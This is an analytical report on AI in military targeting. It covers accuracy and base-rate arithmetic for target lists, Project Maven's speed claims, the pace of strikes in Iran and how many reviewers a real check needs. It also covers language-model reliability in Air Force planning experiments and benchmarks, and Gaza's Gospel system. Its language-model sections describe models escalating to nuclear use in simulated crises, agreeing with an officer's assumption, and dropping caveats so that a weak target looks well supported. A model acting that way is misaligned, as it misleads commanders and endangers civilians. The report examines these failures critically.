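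A confidence threshold offers less protection when a program is overconfident. If a program is right a quarter of the time but about 90 per cent confident, a threshold of 80 per cent will probably let through many mistakes. Developers can recalibrate the confidence scores for new conditions, but they need correctly labelled examples from those conditions and may have very few in the first week of a war. Errors that look plausible are also harder for a reviewer to catch, such as AI planning software's failure to match the sensor to the weather (Breaking Defense, 2025).

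### How a 98.8 per cent accurate system can be wrong a third of the time

Even a correct accuracy figure can leave out most of what matters about a list of targets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software scores all 1,000,000 people in a territory, of whom 20,000 are combatants and 980,000 are civilians. The software has a recall of 90 per cent, so it flags 18,000 of the combatants and misses 2,000. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians.

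An error rate of 1 per cent among 980,000 civilians puts 9,800 of them on the list by mistake. They make up about 35 per cent of its 27,800 names.

In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of civilians wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [rb + f(1 − b)]

The number of wrong flags rises in proportion to the number of civilians, who outnumber combatants 49 to 1. Cutting f to 0.2 per cent reduces the wrong flags to 1,960, or about 10 per cent of the list. This is roughly the error rate that +972 Magazine's sources gave for Lavender in Gaza.

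Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000,000 people whom the software classifies correctly. In the first case, it gets 18,000 combatants and 970,200 civilians right, so its accuracy is 98.8 per cent. A seller could truthfully advertise that figure, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate, because it would classify all 980,000 civilians correctly and miss all 20,000 combatants.

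The table varies the number of combatants and the false-flag rate while recall stays at 90 per cent.

| Combatants per 1,000,000 people | Civilians wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% | 98.8% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 18,000 | 1,960 | 10% | 99.6% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% | 99.0% |
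| 200,000 | 1% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 4% | 97.2% |

The last two rows show the same software used on two populations. It is 99 per cent accurate where combatants are rare, but most of its flags there are wrong, while nearly all its flags are right where combatants are common, even though its overall accuracy is lower. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy would therefore prefer the result in which most flags are wrong.

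In Bateman and Manson, Manson says people in the American armed forces have told her they would accept a higher risk of error in a fight at sea in the western Pacific than in a city, because they expect commercial ships and small civilian boats to have left the area by then. Nearly everything that remained would be hostile, and with a base rate that high, even a mediocre detector would produce few wrong flags. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument fails if the fishing boats are still there, and the detector can't be relied on to reveal them.

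Precision is a better guide to a target list than accuracy, but it is still an average. A list that is 90 per cent correct may include one person whom three independent sources identify and another who once shared a phone with a suspect. A commander can't tell from the figure which of the two they are considering. Even if the system correctly identifies a combatant, a strike may not be justified, since that person may be in a flat full of children. Viveros Álvarez adds that an advertised success rate can be misleading when a system keeps learning from new data, because the rate changes as it learns. A commander who wants to know whether a nomination is sound therefore has to look at the evidence behind it and at how old that evidence is.

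### Are people any better?

An error rate means little unless it is compared with what would happen without the software. In the 2024 figures, human analysts got about one identification in six wrong, which was still 24 percentage points better than the software. But those figures cover only material that both had examined, and much of the case for AI concerns material that no human would ever see.

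Project Maven began with drone video that analysts had no time to watch, and satellites also produce more images than analysts can view. CSIS quotes a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Suppose, again with invented quantities, that 10,000 images each contain one tank, and that analysts have time for 1,000 of them while the software processes them all. If the 2024 percentages measure recall, the analysts find 840 tanks (84% of 1,000) and the software finds 6,000 (60% of 10,000). The software finds about seven times as many tanks, even though it misses a larger share of those in the images it processes.

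Software and human analysts are difficult to compare because software that misses fewer targets can also flag more false ones, such as tractors. Missed targets are mainly a problem for the military, while false ones are mainly a problem for civilians. Software and analysts also make mistakes in different patterns. A tired analyst might overlook one truck, but a model that can't recognise trucks under snow will miss all of them until somebody notices.

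In practice, the choice is usually between analysts with the software and analysts without it. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, argues that testers should evaluate the whole arrangement, including the data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work. It says that a model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs. This seems right, and it limits the use of both well-known figures, because neither measures analysts working with Maven. The 60 per cent is for Maven's nominations before analysts had checked them, and the 84 per cent is for analysts working without Maven.

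### Can AI make targeting more accurate?

Manson says that in Afghanistan the software began to pick out people whom human screeners had not seen on the video. Better detection could save civilians as well as find enemies, because someone who notices a person near a building can call off a strike. But she gives no count of these detections, or of the times the software detected a person who wasn't there.

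AI could also leave people more time for judgment. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before these tools analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is a rough estimate, and Cukor may be biased because he built the tools. Any gain in accuracy would depend on commanders letting analysts use the saved time for checking instead of asking them for more targets.

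Automated cross-checks may be the most promising idea. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, cites targeting experts who hope that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies. A simple program could warn an analyst that a listed barracks now appears on a public map as a clinic. A false alarm would take the analyst a few minutes to check, which is far less serious than a false target. An army could already test the idea by running such a program on old target files with known mistakes.

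According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure. It also measures only time, and Shoker and Dorsey rightly object that faster validation is not necessarily accurate.

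One paper concludes that public evidence that AI systematically reduces civilian casualties is poor and contested. It contrasts claims of precision with Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. The count is a good reason to doubt those claims, but it can't show that AI made targeting less accurate, because civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes, the weapons used and how close people live to the targets. Nobody knows how the same campaign would have gone without the software.

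People involved in the programme have told Manson that they can control the errors fairly well. She said in an NPR interview (Burnett and Kelly, 2026) that this "needs to be continually tested". Even if they are right, a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, because the number of targets can grow. CSIS estimates that Maven helped American forces strike ten times as many targets on the first day of the war on Iran as they could have before. If the software had halved the share of wrong targets while the number of targets grew tenfold, the number of wrong targets would still have risen fivefold.

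## How much faster are targeting decisions made?

The time it takes to find a possible target, the time it takes to approve it, and the number of targets that forces strike in a day are different quantities. People often confuse them by treating the number of targets struck in Iran as a measure of how fast AI lets commanders decide.

The time taken to decide on a target and the number of targets struck per day can change independently. Suppose staff watch a furniture workshop for three months, a lawyer and a commander spend an hour reviewing it, and it joins a list that then has 1,000 targets. If aircraft hit the whole list on the first day of a war, the daily total is 1,000, although none of the decisions was quick. Conversely, a commander might approve a strike on a rocket launcher two minutes after a drone spots it, but do so only once that week.

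### The exercises of the XVIII Airborne Corps

In the summer of 2020, at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, an AI program found a disused tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm the target. Once they had, the system sent a firing command to a rocket launcher, which destroyed the tank. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reprints the opening of a Bloomberg feature, describes this as the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

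The XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) first reported the best-known result, that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. Probasco doesn't define "performance", so the 20 people may have matched the older cell in targets per day, in minutes per target or in both. Probasco also doesn't report how many mistakes either cell made. The comparison probably favours the newer cell, which worked against practice targets, while the 2003 cell was at war. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and the 20 people don't include their employees. A 99 per cent saving in staff is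 therefore hard to accept as stated, though a large saving is believable.

The reported speedup is believable because much of the old work was clerical. Probasco writes that without the software, soldiers did everything by hand, from collecting the data to matching munitions to targets and getting permission. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled people moving detections between eight or nine separate systems. Eliminating that copying shortens the time from detection to approval without reducing the time people spend on judgment.

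But the software has also replaced some of the people, Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle where a human was involved, and computers were taking over at three of them. A person still made the final decision to strike. Manson's reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has since repeated the comparison with 2003 in a speech covered by Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), and CSIS quoted it in 2026 as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but neither independently confirms it. Whitworth also said that in a recent exercise, one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. That time includes both finding and approving the target,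 but the claim comes from a single cell, and Whitworth didn't say how many hours or minutes.

Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split that work and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to recognize a tractor and dismiss it as a target, but not to find out what a former furniture workshop is now used for.

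### Eighty approvals an hour

One officer reportedly approved about 30 targets an hour without Maven and 80 with it. These figures probably come from the same Bloomberg feature and seem to be the officer's own estimate, not a count from a log. If the officer never paused, they would average two minutes per target without Maven and 45 seconds with it.

Whether 45 seconds is too short depends on what the officer is approving. Confirming that a yellow box on a satellite image surrounds a tank may take five seconds. Approving an attack requires considering who is nearby, how old the evidence is and what the strike would achieve, which nobody can do in 45 seconds unless others have already done most of the assessment.

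Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on the screen. According to GZERO Media (2026), the targeter could see little about why the machine had flagged each target. If these were only potential targets, legal review and the commander's decision were probably still to come. The habit is still worrying, because people who review the file later may treat an accepted label as an established fact. Intelligence sources have described even shorter checks in Gaza, of about 20 seconds.

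Claims about speed in real operations tend to be vaguer. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, according to DefenseScoop. He didn't name the processes, but he had just been talking about sifting through data, so he probably meant searching data rather than approving targets. Manson says in Bateman and Manson that in Ukraine, the Ukrainians sometimes sent a weapon at something only seconds after the Americans found it. That interval doesn't include the time spent searching.

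CSIS also cites an anonymous official who told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. GZERO Media may be describing the same gain when it reports that the number of targets Maven can process in a day rose from around 1,000 to 5,000 once the military added language models. These figures don't show how many targets people approved or how many aircraft could attack.

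### The pace of strikes in Iran

On 2 March 2026 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Central Command reported 900 for the first day, 300 for the second and 500 for the third, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). After 38 days, Caine put the total at more than 13,000, including 4,000 dynamic targets, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day.

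The daily rate declined over time, which the average does not show. The table below uses the early updates and later editions of Central Command's running summary, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The daily rates are approximate because Central Command rounded its later totals.

| Period | Total struck by the end | New targets per day | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 900 | 900 | The Jerusalem Post |
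| Days 2–3 | 1,700 | 400 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Days 4–13 | about 6,000 | 430 | CENTCOM |
| Days 14–29 | over 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| Days 30–38 | over 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

These figures all count targets. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) warns against mixing target counts with counts of strikes or munitions, since one strike can involve several bombs and one target can need several strikes.

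Even so, the pace was exceptional. Airwars conservatively estimates that the United States and Israel together hit about 1,000 targets a day in the first days of the war. Israel had averaged about 480 a day in the opening weeks in Gaza. It claimed to have hit 1,600 targets in one day in Lebanon in September 2024, but only 280 on a day later that week. The American-led coalition against the Islamic State took six months to hit just over 3,000 targets.

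### How much of that pace came from AI?

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, but Al-Monitor (2026) wrote that "it can be assumed" that Maven's speed had played a central role. This assumption is weak for the first day.

Caine said the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against these targets. More than 100 aircraft took off in a single coordinated wave, and warships fired Tomahawk missiles. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* likewise attributes the first 1,000 targets to a long-standing Central Command list. Central Command had been using Maven in operations since 2023, so Maven may have helped to compile that list, and it may also have helped to assign the weapons. But no matter how many of these targets the aircraft hit in one day, staff had time to check them before the war.

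A comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq gives reason to doubt CSIS's estimate that Maven increased the number of first-day targets tenfold. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper called the attack on Iran nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq, which American forces carried out without Maven. Cooper may have meant firepower rather than targets, so the two statements don't directly contradict each other. Still, if American forces could manage about half the scale without Maven, the software probably didn't increase the number of targets tenfold.

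The 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen supports the same conclusion. Central Command already had Maven, yet by Airwars' count American forces hit just under 20 targets a day over 52 days. The software had improved by the time of the Iran campaign, but Iran also had far more military sites than the Houthis, and the United States sent a much larger force to attack them.

After the first day, the pace of strikes seems to have depended largely on weapons and aircraft. CSIS suggests the pace eased at first because Central Command was saving long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It picked up between days 7 and 10, when weaker Iranian air defences allowed aircraft to fly closer and drop bombs costing less than $100,000. It then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. By 28 March, CENTCOM had counted more than 11,000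 combat flights, roughly one for every target. If Maven really could process 5,000 targets a day, something other than its capacity limited the strikes to a tenth of that.

AI is more likely to have sped up targeting later in the war. CSIS thinks that targets were probably added more slowly as the original list ran out, because staff had to identify, validate and plan an attack on each new one. Software that speeds up this work would matter more at that point. Airwars cites a similar problem in Israel, where +972 Magazine reported that the air force had once run out of targets of military value after striking 100 to 200 targets a day. The Gospel system later helped it find more.

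AI may also have contributed more to the 4,000 dynamic targets. At the 31 March briefing, also transcribed by Iran Watch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that pilots had carried out 200 dynamic strikes the night before, on targets they received in flight, in addition to planned strikes. To strike a mobile launcher, somebody has to find it, match it with an aircraft and pass on its location before it moves. Maven can help with each step. However, Caine attributed the shift towards dynamic targets to air superiority, which let aircraft operate more freely over Iran.

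Some of the remaining 9,000 or so targets may not have come from the pre-war list, since staff could find a target one day and plan a strike for the next. So at most about 70 per cent of all the targets came from that list. There is no public figure for how many of the other targets Maven found, or how many of them American forces would have hit without it.

### How many reviewers would a real check need?

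The staff needed for a given pace follows from a simple formula:

reviewers at work = targets per hour × hours spent on each check

A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. If each target needed a 30-minute check, about 21 reviewers would have to be working at all times, or 63 people in three eight-hour shifts. If each check took 45 seconds, one person could review all 1,000 in 12.5 hours.

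The table applies the formula to four rates, with the number of reviewers rounded up.

| Rate | 45 seconds each | 10 minutes each | 30 minutes each | 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 a day (average in Iran) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 29 |
| 1,000 a day (first day in Iran) | 1 | 7 | 21 | 84 |
| 5,000 a day (Maven's reported capacity) | 3 | 35 | 105 | 417 |
| 1,000 an hour (the Army's goal) | 13 | 167 | 500 | 2,000 |

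These are minimum numbers, calculated as if nominations arrive evenly, one person checks each, and none are rejected. If reviewers reject one nomination in five, they have to check 1,250 to approve 1,000. Having two people check each nomination independently doubles the staff needed.

Twenty-one reviewers is not many for a force that had sent thousands of people to the region, although they would need the right training. The pace in Iran therefore doesn't prove that the checks were hasty. Reviewers could also have done much of the checking before the day of the attack. A 30-minute check of 1,000 listed targets takes 500 hours, which five people can complete in two and a half working weeks. On the day, four people working around the clock could spend five minutes per target confirming that nothing had changed.

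Dynamic targets are harder because extra staff can't always shorten a check. If a missile launcher is likely to drive off within ten minutes, a 30-minute review will probably finish too late, however many reviewers there are. More people would let the headquarters examine more launchers at once. They could also split the work on a single launcher, with one person searching the no-strike list while another watches the video for civilians, but somebody would still have to combine the results before the launcher leaves.

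### Does speed squeeze out checking?

Critics argue that faster targeting leaves people less time to notice mistakes. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval "could end up just being a mere formality". Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is already eroding. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites the strike on the school in Minab to argue that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate them.

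That strike is weak evidence about speed because the reported cause was an outdated record. Extra time doesn't help reviewers who check a target only against such a record.

Supporters of the software reply that the time it saves on routine work can go into checking. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, which suggests that there was a lot of time to save. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but offers no measurement of rigour.

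Whether the reply holds depends on how many targets commanders ask for. Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes on each target, 97 gathering data and 3 analysing it, and software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes. If the number of targets stays the same, the analyst has 93 minutes to analyse each one. If commanders want ten times as many, the analyst has 10 minutes per target, 7 for gathering data and the same 3 as before for analysis. If they want more than that, each target gets less analysis than it did before the software, with about 80 seconds left at twelve times as many.

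The limited public evidence suggests that armed forces have mostly used the gains to increase output rather than to check more carefully. The result that officials repeat from Scarlet Dragon is that 20 people did the work of 2,000. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, assessed the project by the efficiency of targeting. The Army states its goal as a number of decisions per hour. This evidence shows that the organisation was trying to improve efficiency and output, but it doesn't prove that reviewers in Iran had too little time.

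Manson told Hendrix that judging the quality of vetting would require the military to disclose how long each decision took and how many sources staff used to corroborate each target. Much of that information may already exist, because people involved with these systems have told her that the systems tag every piece of data and make each step traceable. If so, Central Command could compare review times and rejection rates for the first day of the war with those for the night of 200 dynamic strikes. A sharp drop in both would support the critics. If reviewers consulted second sources and rejected nominations as often as before, that would be the first evidence for the claim that saved time goes into checking.

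## How reliable are language models in military planning?

Language models reportedly produced the latest increase in targeting speed, but nobody has published how often their output inside Maven is wrong. The public evidence comes from planning experiments, a benchmark and simulated crises, none of which tested a system in service.

Language models can search and summarise documents, rank options, and draft courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to a commander. COA-GPT, a research system described in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), takes mission information as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds.

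### What does Claude do inside Maven?

Published accounts of Claude's role conflict. Klare describes commanders using Claude with Maven to list and rank targets. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other components but doesn't recommend targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven suggests targets and helps to rank them. People who know Palantir's plans told Albergotti that the company expects language models to do more of the planning in future.

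These accounts may describe the same arrangement. If Claude passes an officer's request to the component that ranks targets and then words the answer, an observer could easily say that Claude ranked the targets. An interface can cause errors of its own, because a poor search or a missing document changes what the officer sees.

All three accounts date from the spring of 2026. Since then the Pentagon has credited Grok with similar work, and its dispute with Anthropic makes it unclear what Claude still does there. There is also no public information on how accurate the summaries are, whether staff open the original documents, or whether summaries end up in target files.

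### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each time, software teams had a week or two to build a tool for one step of battle management. Military personnel then worked through a simulated fight with and without the tools.

The Air Force's own figures for the first experiment are in Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). Its figures for the second are in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and those for the third are in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

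| Experiment | Task | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Three times as many valid solutions; errors "on par" with humans |
| DASH-2, July | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with humans; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September | Draft courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | Best tool 97% viable and tactically valid, humans 48% |

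The speed figures for DASH-2 seem to contradict each other. Major General Robert Claude, who has no connection with the model, said the tools generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from this that the tools were 400 times faster per plan. But in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the difference at 16-fold.

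The 400-fold figure compares the time per plan. Comparing the total times, eight seconds and 16 minutes, gives a 120-fold difference. A sixteen-fold gain would cut the 16 minutes to one, and that minute might include the time an operator needs to enter the task and read the answer. This is a guess, because the Air Force hasn't published what it timed, but a figure that includes the operator's time would be more useful to a commander.

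The accounts also conflict on quality. According to the official release, the software was as accurate as humans, but General Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he cited a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Both statements can be true if the humans also made many mistakes. But at the same error rate, whoever generates more solutions also generates more bad ones. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not. The tools also ranked their solutions, so most of the bad ones may have been far down the list. The most useful figure would be how often the top-ranked solution was valid, but the Air Force hasn't released it.

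The DASH-3 result, 97 per cent against 48, compares the best tool with typical human performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and that one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the humans often forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance so that its software could use them. Ohlund also said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

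The simulation couldn't fully model weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed the kind of mistake General Claude described after DASH-2. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce, but the Air Force hasn't specified which tools contained language models. DASH-3 is good evidence that software can beat stressed people at combining a lot of unfamiliar but well-organised data, but much weaker evidence of how a chatbot would handle disordered intelligence reports.

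Later experiments have added little evidence about the quality of the tools' output. In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for all three tasks in one workflow. Captain Adam Sochia said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was continuing. Henley's release on the next experiment, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, has no accuracy figures either.

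Those figures matter more when tools depend on each other. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. A chain of three tools also makes it harder for officers to judge roughly what the answer should look like. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses, because officers can make that judgement for them.

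### Can a language model define the problem?

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, which is closer to ordinary staff work. In mission analysis, a staff reads everything available and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Each of ten invented crises came with ten to twelve documents, including unconfirmed reports and figures that didn't match. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs, and another language model graded them.

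The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements whose answer was stated in one document, 49 per cent of those that combined several facts, and 33 per cent of those that called for inference. The lowest score was 31 per cent, for identifying what the commander still needed to know.

At least 60 per cent of the missed requirements were omissions, under 2 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported content, and 28 per cent were unclassified. A typical brief also contained three to five of the specific mistakes the experts had listed, such as treating an attribution made with moderate confidence as confirmed fact. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence, including every brief for one of the crises.

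The benchmark has no briefs written by people, so it can't show whether a human staff would do better than 62 per cent. The 3,000-word limit probably caused some of the omissions, although real briefs have limits too. The credentialed planners who checked the grading often disagreed with one another about whether a brief had met a requirement. Still, the models were consistently much better at repeating what the documents stated than at working out what followed from it.

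### What have the wargames found?

Researchers have also used language models to play national leaders in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), five models each ran eight invented nations, and all five tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. The researchers called their results an illustrative proof of concept. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), other researchers compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the simulated teams' behaviour.

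The models in those studies are now old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other and copies of themselves. Both sides issued nuclear threats or alerts in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. No model made a concession, even when losing.

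Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far more restraint. They asked eight models to choose between courses of action in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made a nuclear launch the winning move in an imaginary board game. The opponent couldn't retaliate, and Touchent told the model in its instructions that its leadership expected it to win. All three of these recent studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

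| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options for a government | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state against another model over many turns | Tactical weapons in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game that a launch would win | 93–100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one in a single answer. Still, the percentages vary too widely for any of them to be a general measure of how aggressive GPT-5.2 is. Even within Payne's study, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with a deadline.

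In the simulations, the models' answers changed easily. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and the five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. That difference may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than a bias.

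Language can have a larger effect. In an evenly balanced version of the board game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Touchent found no such effect in five of the nine models, and most of those five launched in almost every run in any language.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as an opportunity. When they added fewer than 50 words asking a small model to consider how to de-escalate, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if so few words can halve escalation, careless wording might raise it, and an officer in a hurry may not know whether theirs will.

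Simulated crises also represent the work of a headquarters poorly. The language model plays the leader or recommends a move, and no lawyer, analyst or sceptical colleague reviews its answer before it takes effect. In staff work, an officer might ask for three options, discard two and rewrite the third. The simulations can reveal tendencies worth testing for, but they can't show how often a model's advice would change what a commander does. Measuring that would require an experiment in which officers plan with and without the model and researchers record which suggestions reach the final plan.

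### Errors specific to language models

Language models produce text that is likely to follow the text before it. That text can be plausible but false, so a model may invent a unit's name or a date. Reviewers can catch such errors fairly easily if each statement links to a source document and they have time to open it. Henley reports Ohlund's warning that models not trained on military jargon and acronyms may carry a particular risk.

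A model's tendency to agree with its user is harder to notice. If an officer asks why a furniture workshop is a drone factory, the model may give a good list of reasons and leave out the evidence that it is a workshop. Rosen and Anderson-Samways raised this risk, but there seems to be no public measurement of it in military planning. An army could test for it cheaply by having two officers ask the model about the same file, one convinced that the building is a target and the other that it isn't, and comparing the answers.

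A language model can sound confident even when rewording the question would change its answer. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found this problem when models answered in their own words too, so it isn't just a product of multiple-choice tests. An officer who asks once sees one firm recommendation and can't tell whether a second attempt would have produced a different one. Asking several times exposes the inconsistency but uses up some of the time the software was meant to save.

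Omitted caveats may be the most dangerous of these errors, because the summary can be free of false statements. Suppose an analyst has this invented report on the workshop:

> Source A said fourteen months ago that drone parts were arriving at the workshop. Source B later said the same, but may have heard it from Source A. Satellite images from this week show long crates in the yard. The crates could contain timber. A furniture shop's van stopped there twice last week.

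A language model shortens it for the target file:

> Two sources report deliveries of drone parts to the workshop. Satellite images from this week show long crates in the yard.

Both sentences are accurate, but the summary leaves out the age of the reports, the doubt about whether the sources are independent, the innocent explanation for the crates, and the van. A staff officer who has to fit the case on one line of a target list then writes "drone workshop, two sources, recent imagery". The target looks well supported to the commander and to a lawyer who works from the same summary. If either of them asks the model to explain its conclusion, it may repeat only the selected facts.

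People also drop caveats when they summarise. But if the commander asks whether there is any contrary evidence, an analyst who has read the whole report may remember the furniture van, while a staff officer who has read only the summary can't. To protect the most important caveats, the target file could have separate fields for the date of the last direct report, the number of independent sources and any contrary evidence, which software would copy without rewording. The commander would then see "last direct report fourteen months ago, one confirmed independent source, furniture van seen last week".

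## What is known about human review of AI-recommended targets in Gaza?

The war in Gaza has produced the most detailed public testimony about what people check before approving a target recommended by software. Nearly all of it comes from anonymous Israeli soldiers, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of it. The soldiers and the IDF agree that the software exists and that a person approves each target, but they disagree about how much that person checked, especially in the first weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

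### From data to a list

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. The fullest public description is Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation for The Washington Post, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*. Gospel draws on hundreds of smaller algorithms that search a shared store of intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data. One searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. Gospel then gives the coordinates of a suspected tunnel, launcher or other target. An analyst vets the suggestion, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank, the military's standing list of places and people to attack. Before the war, a military lawyer also had to validate each entry.

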